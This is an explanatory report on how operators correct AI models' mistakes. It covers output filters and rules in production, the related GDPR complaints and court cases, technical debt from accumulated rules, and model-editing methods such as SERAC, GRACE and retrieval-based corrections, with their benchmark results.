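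OpenAI described a similar difficulty with the training data itself when someone asked for a copy of everything about them that it had used in training. Ireland's Data Protection Commission recounts the exchange in its *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025). OpenAI said it had no index of the data by person. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find every mention. It searched for the person's email address, found nothing, and promised to filter their verified data out of future training runs, which would not change existing models. The Commission closed the case after the complainant stopped replying, so it never ruled on whether the promise was enough.

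### How regulators and courts have treated filters

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has brought two complaints that could settle whether hiding a falsehood satisfies the GDPR. It filed the first in April 2024 on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts.

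The second complaint concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer got his home town and number of sons right. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) asks Norway's regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model until its answers about Holmen are accurate.

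The group argues that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shows, so blocking the output is not enough. That argument is stronger if the weights store a false claim about Holmen. If the model instead made up a plausible story because it lacked information about him, it is less clear what OpenAI would have to erase.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. OpenAI had released a new model that searches the web when asked about people, so it has current text to work from. Unlike a name filter, search can prevent a falsehood and still give the user an answer.

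Both complaints ended up with the Irish regulator. The latest public records from noyb list the first as still pending in late 2025 (*C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*) and Holmen's as still pending in November 2026.

Regulators' general guidance is less favourable to filters than the industry wanted. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, held a consultation in 2024, which it summarised in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. AI developers mostly said that retraining a model to remove someone's data was impractical and that they should use output filters to handle correction and erasure. Campaigners disagreed. Privacy International's *PI response to ICO consultation on data subject rights and generative AI* calls filters "inherently unreliable" because they cannot cover every case. The ICO concluded that filters "may not be sufficient", since the data stay in the model.

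CNIL is more permissive in its January 2026 guidance. It considers retraining the most effective remedy but accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, or as a stopgap until the next training run. The operator has to show that the filter is effective and that people cannot get round it. A list of exact strings would probably not meet that standard.

CNIL also prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have complained. For example, software could replace every personal name it recognises with a placeholder. That could suit a tool for summarising insurance claims, but not a chatbot that people ask about politicians and authors. Where a blacklist is unavoidable, CNIL wants the operator to check whether the blocks reveal who objected. ChatGPT's list illustrates the risk, because strangers worked out the names on it in about a week and were soon guessing what each person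 had complained about.

German courts have ordered companies to stop particular false claims. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, whose chatbot Grok had claimed on the social network X that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact. heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that xAI must ensure Grok no longer makes the claim. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the court's position makes operators liable for publicly accessible false statements.

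On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries its search engine generates, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. That order is provisional too, and Google had a month to appeal, according to TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*.

An order like the one against xAI forbids a claim, which a chatbot can word in many ways. To be sure of stopping the claim with a string filter, xAI would have to block the word "Campact", which would also prevent Grok from telling users that the claim is false.

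## Rules and lookups that engineers add to models in production

ChatGPT's list of names drew attention because it cut off answers in public. Engineers add similar rules to many other systems, where users may notice only that a suggestion is missing. The fullest account of this practice is still a University of California, Berkeley, study of 18 engineers, which Shankar, Garcia and colleagues first reported in *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022). Their 2024 journal article explains in more detail how rules accumulate around a model.

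### The Berkeley interviews

The researchers recruited engineers in rounds during the 2021–22 academic year. They started with their professional contacts, who worked disproportionately for large companies and in the western United States, then advertised in online communities to reach smaller firms and other industries. The final group had six engineers each from small companies (under 100 employees), medium-sized ones and large ones (1,000 or more), working in fields including self-driving cars, banking, advertising and cybersecurity. The researchers interviewed each engineer by video for 45 to 75 minutes about how they built, released, monitored and repaired models. They then grouped transcript passages by theme, and the main themes were clear by the sixteenth interview.

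Eight of the 18 engineers interviewed said that dealing with a fault in a live model usually took a long time, so they looked for quicker ways to restore performance, mostly by adding rules and filters. Interviews like these are good evidence of what engineers do and why, but they cannot show how common a practice is across the industry. The researchers also did not measure whether any of the rules worked.

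Shankar and colleagues describe an engineer at a small company whose software for picking out names in text missed the name of the Egyptian president, which writers spell in many ways. Rather than retrain the model over one name, the engineer added a string-similarity rule, a lookup that compares words in the text with a stored name and accepts close matches as well as exact ones.

Another engineer, at a financial technology company, worked on a customer-support bot that suggested replies. The model might answer "9 am" when asked when a business opened, even if it had no information about the opening hours. The team therefore withheld every suggested reply that contained a time of day, along with replies for which the model's confidence was too low. "We have a lot of filters," the engineer said. The team got ideas for new filters by stress-testing the model before release and by watching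 what it suggested to a small share of customers. When an odd reply appeared, a colleague who worked on the product would ask whether to add a rule against it.

The time-of-day rule is much broader than the fault. It blocks "We open at 9 am", but also "Your appointment is at 3 pm" when the customer has just booked that slot, and it may let through "We open first thing in the morning". A narrower pattern may not help much. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) searched for sentences stating which parts of a program may depend on which others. A broad keyword pattern picked out 1,645 sentences, and 22% of them were relevant. A stricter pattern picked out 952, of which 28% were relevant, but it missed 29 of 148 sentences known to be relevant.

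The third example comes from a cybersecurity engineer whose model flagged unusual activity. The engineer added rules, based on knowledge of the field, to decide which alarms to show. Suppose a nightly backup copies large amounts of data, much as a thief might. A rule could hide alarms from the backup server between 2 and 3 am. This would spare the staff a false alarm every night, but it would also hide a real theft from that server during that hour. A filter on alarms can do far more damage than a filter on suggested replies.

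### How a string-similarity rule decides

Shankar and colleagues do not describe the measure behind the president rule. A common choice is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character changes that turn one string into another. Each change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Suppose the rule stores "Sisi", for Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, Egypt's president at the time of the interviews, and accepts any word at a distance of 1 or less:

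| Word in the text | Who or what it means | Changes needed | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisi | The president | None | 0 | Correct match |
| Sissi | The president | Insert "s" | 1 | Correct match |
| Seesi | The president | Replace "i" with "e", insert "e" | 2 | Missed |
| Siri | Apple's voice assistant | Replace "s" with "r" | 1 | Wrong match |
| Sisi | Empress Elisabeth of Austria, by her nickname | None | 0 | Wrong match |

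Raising the limit to 2 would catch "Seesi", but also the ordinary word "visit", which differs only in its first letter and the added "t". No limit can exclude mentions of the empress, because her nickname is spelled the same way.

Comparing full names avoids most of these accidents. Engineers can also divide the distance by length, so that the same limit suits short and long names:

*relative distance* = *edit distance* ÷ *length of the longer string*

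"Abdel Fattah el-Sisi" has 20 characters, counting spaces and the hyphen. The spelling "Abdul Fattah al-Sisi" is two changes away, a relative distance of 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10. The name of Sudan's military leader, "Abdel Fattah al-Burhan", is seven changes away and has 22 characters. Dividing by the longer length gives 7 ÷ 22, or 0.32. A limit of 0.2 would therefore match the alternate spelling and exclude al-Burhan. But news articles often give the full name once and then write only "Sisi", which is 16 deletions away, or 0.80. The rule would therefore miss most mentions.

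The engineer could add a second rule that accepts the surname alone if the full name appeared earlier in the same article. The second rule would depend on the first, so anyone changing the limit in one would have to consider the other. Spelling is also a poor guide to meaning. The research methods SERAC and GRACE instead use learned measures to decide when a stored correction applies.

### How filters pile up

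Writing a rule is usually easier than working out which rule to write. *HardwareDx* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses faulty machines in datacentres, partly with rules that engineers can mostly write as settings instead of code. Some of these rules override the usual scoring and trigger a particular repair when a signal is unambiguous. Updating the system's rules is straightforward, but working out which ones to add takes significant engineering time. In the Berkeley examples, the engineer could already tell from a visible mistake which rule was needed, and only had to write the filter.

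When the model makes another mistake, somebody complains and engineers add another filter. They have little reason to remove filters, because an unnecessary one produces no error message.

Suppose the support bot's developers later connect it to a list of opening hours, and only five of every 100 replies that mention a time are now wrong. The filter still withholds all 100, so, like ChatGPT's block on Brian Hood's name, it hides the improvement that would justify removing the filter.

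Engineers may leave a filter in place even when they suspect it is obsolete. One who worked on recommender systems at a large company said that removing old filters was too risky even after the models had improved, because it might cause failures elsewhere. This concern is reasonable when rules depend on one another. Ten filters can be switched on or off in 1,024 combinations, far more than a team is likely to test. The people who understood the filters may also have left. Another engineer described parts of a system that nobody touched because they were already running and their main developer had left the company.

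The cybersecurity engineer called the result a "pipeline jungle", where "you have to hold so much context in your brain" to make one change. A pipeline is the chain of programs that carries data to a model and passes on the model's answers. Shankar and colleagues concluded that most of the pipelines they heard about were jungles.

### Where the argument came from

The phrase comes from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), by a group of engineers at Google. Technical debt is a programmers' metaphor for the extra work a team faces later when it has to work around a shortcut it took to save time. The group had already applied the idea to machine learning in a workshop paper, *Machine Learning: The High-Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley, Davydov and colleagues, 2014).

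In the 2015 paper, "pipeline jungle" means tangled code that prepares data for a model. The Berkeley engineers also used the term for filters and extra models. The same paper's term "correction cascade" more closely describes the problem with fixes added after a model.

A correction cascade begins when a team needs a slightly different answer from the one an existing model gives and, instead of changing that model, trains a second one to correct its output. Other teams may then train further corrections on top. Suppose a model predicts delivery times that are always ten minutes too short, and a correction adds ten minutes so that customers get accurate times. If the first model's developers then remove its error, the correction still adds ten minutes, and customers get times ten minutes too long. The improved model makes the product worse, so the company has a reason not to release it. Sculley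 and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock". They advise teams to teach the original model to distinguish the new problem from the old one, or to accept the extra work of building a separate model.

A hand-written rule that adds ten minutes would cause the same deadlock. The time-of-day filter would not, because it only withholds replies. If the bot improves, the filter withholds more correct replies but does not make them wrong. Rules that rewrite answers therefore need more attention when the model changes than rules that block them.

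Leaving old code in place can also be dangerous. Sculley and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. This is a single case from trading software, so it doesn't show how often old filters around models cause harm.

The argument is based mostly on experience. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, classes the 2015 paper as a conceptual essay drawn from work at Google. The interviews support the argument with independent accounts from other companies, but they do not measure how much of a burden the old rules are.

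A long-lived set of rules can contain a lot of duplication. *A Tree-based Approach for Detecting Redundant Business Rules* (2017) analysed rules for checking the valuation of investment funds. In one set of 145 rules, the software marked 73 as potentially redundant because they overlapped with others. These rules checked financial data rather than a model's answers.

Fraud detection is a closer comparison, because it commonly combines a trained model with rules that experts write. These rules lose value as criminals change their methods. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and Bravo, 2020) describes a tool that measures what each rule contributes and searches for a smaller set that performs as well. The tool kept about half of one client's rules and about a fifth of another's while maintaining measures such as the share of fraud caught. The researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection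 software, and tested their own tool on only two clients. Even so, the result suggests that a team can safely delete many old rules if it can measure what they do.

### How common the practice is

*Machine Learning in the Wild* (Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the code in 173 open-source projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and self-driving cars. In 45 of them, a model's output led to a decision or recommendation. Of those 45, 40 processed the output before using it, and five used it unchanged.

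Of the 49 instances of that processing, the 18 closest to the Berkeley filters were of two kinds. Eleven applied rules from experts, for example to reject a physically implausible acceleration, prevent a prescription of two incompatible drugs or limit how much money went into one stock. Seven required the model's confidence to pass a threshold, such as 80% before blocking an email as phishing. The other 31 instances were not rule layers. Thirteen, the most common kind, put the model's text into a format that the next program could read. Nine fed the result back for another attempt, and another nine compared the answers of several models.

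Arshid and colleagues chose only Python projects that used a popular library from the AI company Hugging Face, and they caution that commercial software may differ. Code also doesn't show whether a rule's author was responding to a failure or planning ahead.

The 2025 survey by Abdelkader and colleagues seems to suggest otherwise. They also asked their 30 respondents what to do when conditions change and a model starts to behave abnormally. Retraining received 21 votes, alerts 17, more monitoring 16 and replacing the model 10. One person suggested undoing the change that caused the problem. The reported answers do not include adding a rule or filter.

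The two findings are compatible. The survey question was about a change in the conditions around a model, which may affect thousands of inputs at once, and a rule for one misspelled name would fix few of them. One of the Berkeley engineers retrained a model every day partly to keep it from going stale. Respondents also said what they thought was appropriate, not what they had done the last time something broke. If they chose from a fixed list of answers that left out filters, they had little reason to mention them.

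### Corrections that hide the model's answer

Many systems now use a language model to read a document or judge a conversation, then apply written rules to decide what happens next. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes 13 ways to combine models and rules, along with five recurring mistakes. One mistake, "Silent Rule Override", happens when ordinary code changes a model's verdict before the official rules are applied to it.

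One example is in the code of a system built for a hackathon, a short programming competition. A language model judged whether an answer met a criterion and replied "yes", "no" or "unclear". A function then changed some of those replies. If the answer matched a text pattern for vagueness, the function changed "yes" to "no". It also used patterns to change "unclear" to "yes" or "no". If it could not reach the model, it recorded "yes".

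The last of these is the most worrying, because a network failure counted as a pass. The rules received only the altered verdict, and the only record of the change was a note in the text that gave the reason. An engineer investigating a wrong "yes" might blame the model, which had never returned an answer.

Handschuh and colleagues recommend storing the model's original reply and writing the correction as a visible rule that takes that reply as input. This would also help engineers check whether old filters are still needed. If the name-finding system stores both the original and corrected names, an engineer can count how often the rule still changes the answer. With only the corrected name, nobody can tell whether a newer model would have recognised the president without the rule.

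### Why rules are still worth having

Without a filter, engineers often have to leave a known fault in place for weeks. The support-bot team found filters more effective than retraining the model to say the right thing, because it wanted to keep some version working with little downtime. Five of the Berkeley engineers also kept an older or simpler model as a fallback, but switching to it affects every user, while a rule can target one fault.

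Engineers can read a rule, so when the bot withholds a reply, they can find the line that checks for a time of day. They can't trace an invented opening hour to a particular weight in the model. A company may also want a rule for reasons its data doesn't reflect. One cloud-computing firm used a model to allocate resources among customers, but its engineers wrote fixed rules for the most critical customers. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, the firm had to reserve resources for hospitals, and it would have made little sense to wait for a model to learn that priority from examples.

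Handschuh and colleagues consider rules necessary when a decision needs a proof, or when a system that acts must never take certain actions. In their tests, however, rules did not always improve results. In conversations of up to 48 questions, a language model with the rules in its prompt handled at least 58 of 60 cases correctly, and a system that kept the rules in separate code handled all 60, a difference too small to be reliable. On another task, a small open model extracted 60% of values correctly alone but only 45% with a rule that required an exact quotation for each value, because the rule rejected correct values.

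Better models also make some rules unnecessary. The interviews with the engineers took place before ChatGPT's release, and a current language model would probably recognise most spellings of the president's name. A team that upgrades its model should therefore check whether each old rule is still needed.

### Limiting the debt

A team can make that check much easier by writing a short record when it adds the rule. For the time-of-day filter, it might look like this, with invented details:

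| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Rule | Withhold any suggested reply that contains a time of day |
| Reason | The model invents opening hours |
| Owner | The support-bot team |
| Tests | Must stop "We open at 9 am"; must pass "We reply within two days" |
| Log | Fired 400 times last month; in a sample of 50, 30 withheld replies were wrong |
| Expiry | 1 March, or when the bot gets access to real opening hours |

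The log has the best evidence behind it, because the fraud researchers could discard rules only after measuring what each one contributed. But fraud is usually discovered when a customer complains, and customers can't complain about a good reply that a filter withheld. The support-bot team would have to save the withheld replies and have someone read a sample. Otherwise the log becomes what Handschuh and colleagues call a "Decorative Check", one that a system computes and records but that changes nothing. Engineers at one advertising company in the Berkeley study were building a tool to count how often staff ignored each type of alert and stop showing the useless ones. The same method would work for filters if reviewers marked each time a filter fired by mistake.

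Engineers test their rules in practice, but few have measured how much the tests help. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open language models whose developers use rules to remove bad examples from training data. They keep a collection of real bad examples that earlier checks missed and harmless ones that look suspicious. When they change a rule, they run it on both groups to see whether it has started to miss bad examples or block good ones. The method would work equally well for filters on live answers, though the paper does not report how many errors it prevented.

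The evidence for naming an owner is indirect. Five of the Berkeley engineers said staff turnover made hand-written data checks hard to maintain, because a successor could not tell why the previous engineer had chosen a particular limit. The study did not test whether a named owner solves this problem. A team is probably a safer owner than one person, who may leave.

Giving each rule an expiry date is this report's suggestion. The closest published recommendation comes from Sculley and colleagues, who advise teams to re-examine old experimental code periodically and to reward people as much for deleting things as for improving accuracy. An expiry date should prompt a test rather than switch the rule off automatically, because the original fault may still be there.

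The cybersecurity engineer's team already had a way to run such a test, because it ran new models in "shadow mode", in which a model processes live data but users never see its answers. A team could run its system without one filter in the same way and compare the results with what users received. This would work less well for recommender systems, because users cannot click on recommendations they never see. The engineer who was afraid to remove old filters worked on recommender systems. A team like that could remove the filter for 1% of users first and restore it if the fault came back.

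## SERAC and GRACE: stored corrections that also cover new wordings

Suppose engineers add a lookup to a shop's support bot so that it answers "When do you open on Mondays?" with "9 am". If the lookup requires an exact match, it misses "What time can I come in at the start of the week?" Matching by string similarity would not help, because "When do you open on Sundays?" differs from the stored question by only two characters but has a different answer.

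A correction's scope is the set of inputs it should affect. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of telling a model that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, which was true at the time. The scope includes rewordings of "Who is the UK PM?" and also "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which has a different answer. It excludes "Who is the French president?" The research methods SERAC and GRACE estimate scope in different ways, and both leave the main model's weights unchanged.

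### Three tests of a correction

Most studies of stored corrections report three scores, each a share of test questions:

| Test | Example for the shop's bot | The bot passes if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the correction holds | "When do you open on Mondays?" | "9 am" |
| Generalisation: it carries over to rewordings | "What time can I come in at the start of the week?" | "9 am" |
| Locality: unrelated answers stay the same | "Do you sell gift cards?" | Whatever it answered before, right or wrong |

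A method that does nothing scores 100% for locality, and one that answers "9 am" to everything scores 100% on the other two tests, so each score means little without the others. Some studies also test portability, which is whether the model handles the consequences of a correction, for example when asked "Are you open at 8.30 on Mondays?"

### SERAC: a classifier and a second model

SERAC, the method that Mitchell and colleagues proposed, adds a memory of corrections, a scope classifier and a small second model. It handles a new question in three steps:

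1. The classifier compares the question with every stored correction and gives each pair a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the question is in scope.
2. If the highest score is below 0.5, the main model answers as usual.
3. If the highest score is 0.5 or more, the second model reads the question together with that correction and answers in place of the main model.

The second model takes the correction as input, so it can answer "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" with "the UK", while a lookup would return "Boris Johnson". A correction can also be an instruction. After the researchers stored "Topic: vaccines. Sentiment: positive", a chatbot that had called vaccines dangerous began to praise them.

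The main question-answering test applied ten corrections at once to T5-large, a language model with 770 million weights. "Success" below is the share of in-scope questions the system answered correctly, and "spill-over" is the share of out-of-scope answers that changed.

| Method | Success, rewordings | Spill-over | Success, harder questions | Spill-over, harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.6% | 0.9% | 91.3% | 2.8% |
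| Similarity lookup | 94.4% | 5.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 5.4% | 32.1% | 10.9% |
| Correction added to the main model's prompt | 48.7% | 3.0% | 27.8% | 2.7% |

The similarity lookup returned a stored answer whenever a new question produced similar numbers inside the model. It did almost as well as SERAC on rewordings, but it could only repeat stored answers, and many of the harder questions needed an answer that followed from the correction. The method in the last row used SERAC's classifier to find the correction, then left the main model to answer. T5-large often failed to use the text it was given, so the second model was very useful in 2022.

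Most of SERAC's remaining errors came from misjudging whether a question fell within a correction's scope. On the harder in-scope questions, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time and the second model 98.7%. A slower classifier that read the question and the correction together raised overall success from 92.1% to 98.3%. In a separate fact-checking test, some claims differed from a correction only in a number, such as 105,000 or 111,000 coronavirus deaths. The slower kind of classifier recognised only 70.6% of the closest out-of-scope claims in that test.

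Each stored correction took up about 3 kilobytes. The two extra models needed about half a gigabyte, compared with three gigabytes for the main model. Mitchell and colleagues tested up to 75 corrections at once and found almost no loss. To train the classifier and the second model, an operator first needs a set of example corrections with in-scope and out-of-scope questions.

### GRACE: a codebook inside the model

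A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. Questions with similar meanings tend to produce similar lists. *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, which adds a codebook to one layer and finds matches by comparing these lists rather than the text.

Each entry in the codebook has a key, a radius and a value. The key is the list of numbers that reached the layer when the model made the mistake. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, which GRACE finds by adjusting it in 100 small training steps until the model gives the right answer. The radius sets how close a new input must be to the key for GRACE to use the value:

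*use the value if* *distance to the nearest key* < *that key's radius*

Otherwise the layer works normally. When the operators correct another mistake, GRACE updates the codebook by one of three rules:

| Where the new mistake lies | What GRACE does |
|---|---|
| Farther from the nearest key than that key's radius plus the starting radius | Adds an entry with the starting radius |
| Closer than that, with the same correct answer | Widens the existing entry by the starting radius |
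| Closer than that, with a different correct answer | Splits the space: adds an entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys |

Real layers use hundreds or thousands of numbers per input, but an invented example with two is enough to show how the rules work. Let the starting radius be 3. Entry A, for "When do you open on Mondays?", has its key at (1, 1) and produces "9 am". A second correction with the same answer has widened its radius to 6. Entry B, for "Do you deliver to Ireland?", has its key at (12, 3), a radius of 3 and the answer "Yes". Three customers then ask questions:

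| Question | Position | Nearest key | Distance | Radius | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What time can I come in at the start of the week?" | (5, 5) | A | 5.7 | 6 | "9 am", correct |
| "When do you open on Sundays?" | (4, 5) | A | 5.0 | 6 | "9 am", wrong: the shop is closed |
| "Could you post a parcel to Dublin?" | (12, 7) | B | 4.0 | 3 | The model's own answer: correction missed |

The distance for the Sunday question is √((4 − 1)² + (5 − 1)²) = 5. No radius for A works for both of the first two questions, because it would have to be more than 5.7 to include one and no more than 5 to exclude the other. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes the same point about semantic caches, which save money by reusing a chatbot's old answers for similar new questions. If a wrong match is at least as similar as a right one, any threshold that admits the right one also admits the wrong one.

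Suppose the operators now correct the Sunday question to "We're closed". The answers differ, so GRACE adds a key at (4, 5) and sets both radii to 2.5. The question about the start of the week, which the bot previously answered correctly, is only 1 away from the new key, so the bot now wrongly answers that the shop is closed.

Hartvigsen and colleagues designed GRACE for operators who have a model's mistakes but no training set of example corrections. In their first experiment, they made 1,000 corrections, one after another, to a small T5 model and scored its answers from 0 to 1 by how well the words matched the correct ones. The score on the corrected questions rose from 0.31 to 0.96, while the score on the model's original test fell from 0.72 to 0.69. Fine-tuning on the same mistakes raised the first score to 0.82 and lowered the second to 0.56. A version of SERAC adapted to work without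 its usual training data left both scores unchanged.

Widening let GRACE store the 1,000 corrections in 137 entries. In another experiment, replacing 1,392 false sentences in machine-written biographies took 1,341 entries because nearly every replacement was unique. Answering took 1.32 times as long with GRACE as without it, even with about 4,500 entries. Engineers can inspect an entry and delete it to undo the correction. But GRACE does not update other answers that should change as a result of a correction. Correcting the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to Covid does not change its answer about the second-latest one.

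### Corrections under realistic use

Papers in this field, which researchers call model editing, were reporting success rates of around 96% by 2025. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a success rate of 38.5%. They took questions from three widely used collections, kept those that Llama-2-7b-chat got wrong, and corrected the model's answers one at a time with six methods. They then let the model answer freely and had another language model mark the answers.

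Earlier tests had been more lenient. Many fed the model the correct answer word by word and asked it only for the next word, so an early mistake could not throw off the rest. They also cut the model's answer off at the length of the correct one. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics but then kept repeating his name, a fault that this cutoff would hide.

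GRACE scored 1.2%, the lowest of the six. In a follow-up on Llama-3-8b, Yang and colleagues changed one test condition at a time. GRACE scored 99.8% under the lenient marking, 41.2% when ordinary task instructions came before the question, and zero once the model also had to write its own answer and decide when to stop. The first drop probably happened because extra text changes the numbers that reach GRACE's layer, so even the exact question that the operators corrected can fall outside the stored key's radius. An operator could create the keys with the system prompt already in place, but the earlier messages in a conversation would still vary.

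Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections in a row, which is closer to how a company would use such a method. Average success fell to about 10%. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but got only about 2% of the corrected questions right.

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) trace GRACE's trouble with rewordings to how it measures distance. The list of numbers that represents a question has a direction and a size, and the size changes with details such as the question's length. Their method, HoReN, keeps GRACE's codebook but compares only directions, which raised generalisation from 0.07 to 0.33 in one test. It then moves each new question slightly towards the stored keys it most resembles, which raised the score to 0.93. HoReN does this only once, because repeating it too often would also pull in unrelated questions.

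The table gives their results after 1,000 corrections to Llama-3.1-8B:

| Method | Changes the main model's weights? | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Yes | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| AlphaEdit | Yes | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| UltraEdit | Yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| WISE | No | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GRACE | No | 0.99 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| HoReN | No | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

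HoReN kept all three scores above 0.89 up to 50,000 corrections. But GRACE scored 0.99 for reliability in the same tests, compared with about 2% when Yang and colleagues let models answer freely. This gap suggests that the tests used the lenient kind of marking, so HoReN's scores may also be too high.

HoReN's locality also depends on how different the unrelated questions are from the corrected ones. Fang and colleagues tested it on WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers that Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) built for *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* from real changes to the Wikidata knowledge base. WikiBigEdit's locality questions closely resemble the corrected ones, and HoReN's locality fell to between 0.63 and 0.68. The Sunday question in the shop example resembles a corrected question in the same way.

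### Methods that change the weights

ROME, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit change selected weights in the main model rather than working around it. The corrected model answers as quickly as before, but each change can disturb other answers, including earlier corrections. In Fang and colleagues' tests, AlphaEdit's locality fell from 0.65 after 2,000 corrections to 0.03 after 5,000. In Thede and colleagues' experiments, ROME and the related method MEMIT broke down within the first few hundred corrections.

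Newer methods keep working through more corrections. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers to change for different facts, and gives examples of early and recent corrections that still work after 20,000 corrections. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) finds that with suitable scaling of each change, early corrections can make later ones more stable. It tests UltraEdit, among other methods, over 20,000 corrections. Fang and colleagues measured UltraEdit's locality at 0.42 after 10,000, so a method can keep applying corrections while altering many answers it should leave alone.

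It is also unclear what these methods teach a model. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French. When asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited models still answered "English". All nine weight-editing methods failed negated prompts like this on all four datasets. Liu and colleagues conclude that the edits probably link a name to a word regardless of what the sentence means.

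### Retrieval as a store of corrections

An operator can also keep corrections as ordinary text, retrieve the closest ones when a question arrives, and add them to the main model's prompt. This approach did badly with T5-large in 2022. Newer language models are much better at using information in a prompt, and in recent comparisons retrieval has mostly beaten the specialised methods.

*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) proposes a simple version with a scope check. The system retrieves the stored text closest to the question and prompts the main model to judge whether it is relevant. If it is, the model answers with the text in its prompt. Otherwise, it gets only the question. The main model replaces both SERAC's classifier and its second model, so no training is needed.

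Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, compared this version with GRACE and a range of weight-editing methods. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model given a long series of corrections, this version scored 90% for both reliability and generalisation. AlphaEdit scored 46% and 35%, and GRACE scored 38% and 3%. The researchers He and Song worked on both papers, so this is partly a test of their own method.

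Thede and colleagues independently reached a similar result with a simpler system that retrieved the two closest entries and had no scope check. Across the full WikiBigEdit dataset and five models, it answered the corrected questions almost perfectly. It also correctly answered 78.6% of reworded questions and 66.2% of questions rewritten in the style of characters such as a pirate or a detective. They did not test GRACE. They did test WISE, which also leaves the original weights unchanged, and its accuracy fell back to the uncorrected model's level within 10,000 corrections.

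Retrieval was weak on questions that combine two corrections. For example, answering "Who makes the product that the podcast is named after?" might require one entry recording that the podcast is named after the iPod and another that Apple makes the iPod. The question doesn't mention the iPod, so the second entry is hard to find. The system retrieved both entries for only 10% of such questions, and even then the models often failed to combine them. Accuracy on rewordings of older corrections also fell as the store filled up, and answering took up to twice as long.

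The evidence is mixed. *CRANE* (2026) reports that both GRACE and a method that puts corrections in the prompt failed to generalise on reasoning models that handle images as well as text. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that retrieval normally supplements what a model knows, whereas a correction has to override it. Stored corrections may therefore need firmer wording than reference documents.

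Researchers still use SERAC's basic design. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about images. It stores each correction in a memory, retrieves a likely match for a question, and then uses a trained component to check whether the question is in scope.

### Why companies seem not to use SERAC or GRACE

None of these papers reports a commercial product that uses SERAC, GRACE or a direct descendant. A company could use one without announcing it, but Liu and colleagues write that the family of methods that includes SERAC "has not become the mainstream solution". They say this is because these methods keep growing, adding knowledge without ever discarding what is out of date.

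False matches are probably a bigger obstacle than size. HoReN adds about 4 million numbers per 1,000 corrections, so 50,000 corrections would enlarge a model of 8 billion weights by only about 2.5%. But suppose a chatbot receives a million questions a day, 500 of them within the scope of a stored correction. With HoReN's scores from the table, the operator would fix 465 of the 500 but also change 1% of the other answers, or about 10,000 a day. Locality of 99% could therefore be unacceptable in a product, though the true number of changed answers would depend on how close everyday questions come to the stored ones.

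Work on semantic caches supports this explanation, because a cache must also decide whether a stored answer fits a new question. In *TweakLLM* (2025), about 10% of matches were wrong at a similarity threshold of 0.70. With a stricter setting, 97% of matches were correct, but the cache matched only about a fifth of the questions it could have answered. According to the paper, live systems usually require at least 99% of matches to be correct.

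GRACE's keys are numbers from inside one particular model, so a company that upgrades the model has to rebuild the codebook. A customer who rents a model over a network usually cannot access its layers, and so cannot use GRACE. SERAC avoids both problems because it doesn't need access to the main model's internals, and Mitchell and colleagues moved it between T5 models of different sizes with almost no loss in performance. But SERAC uses a smaller model to answer questions on every corrected topic, and its answers may be worse than the main model's.

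Corrections stored as text still work after a model upgrade, can be used with rented models, and are easy for staff to read and delete. Commercial products already use retrieval, as ChatGPT does when it searches the web for questions about people. A company that has a search system can add a correction by adding a document, so it has little reason to install a codebook as well.

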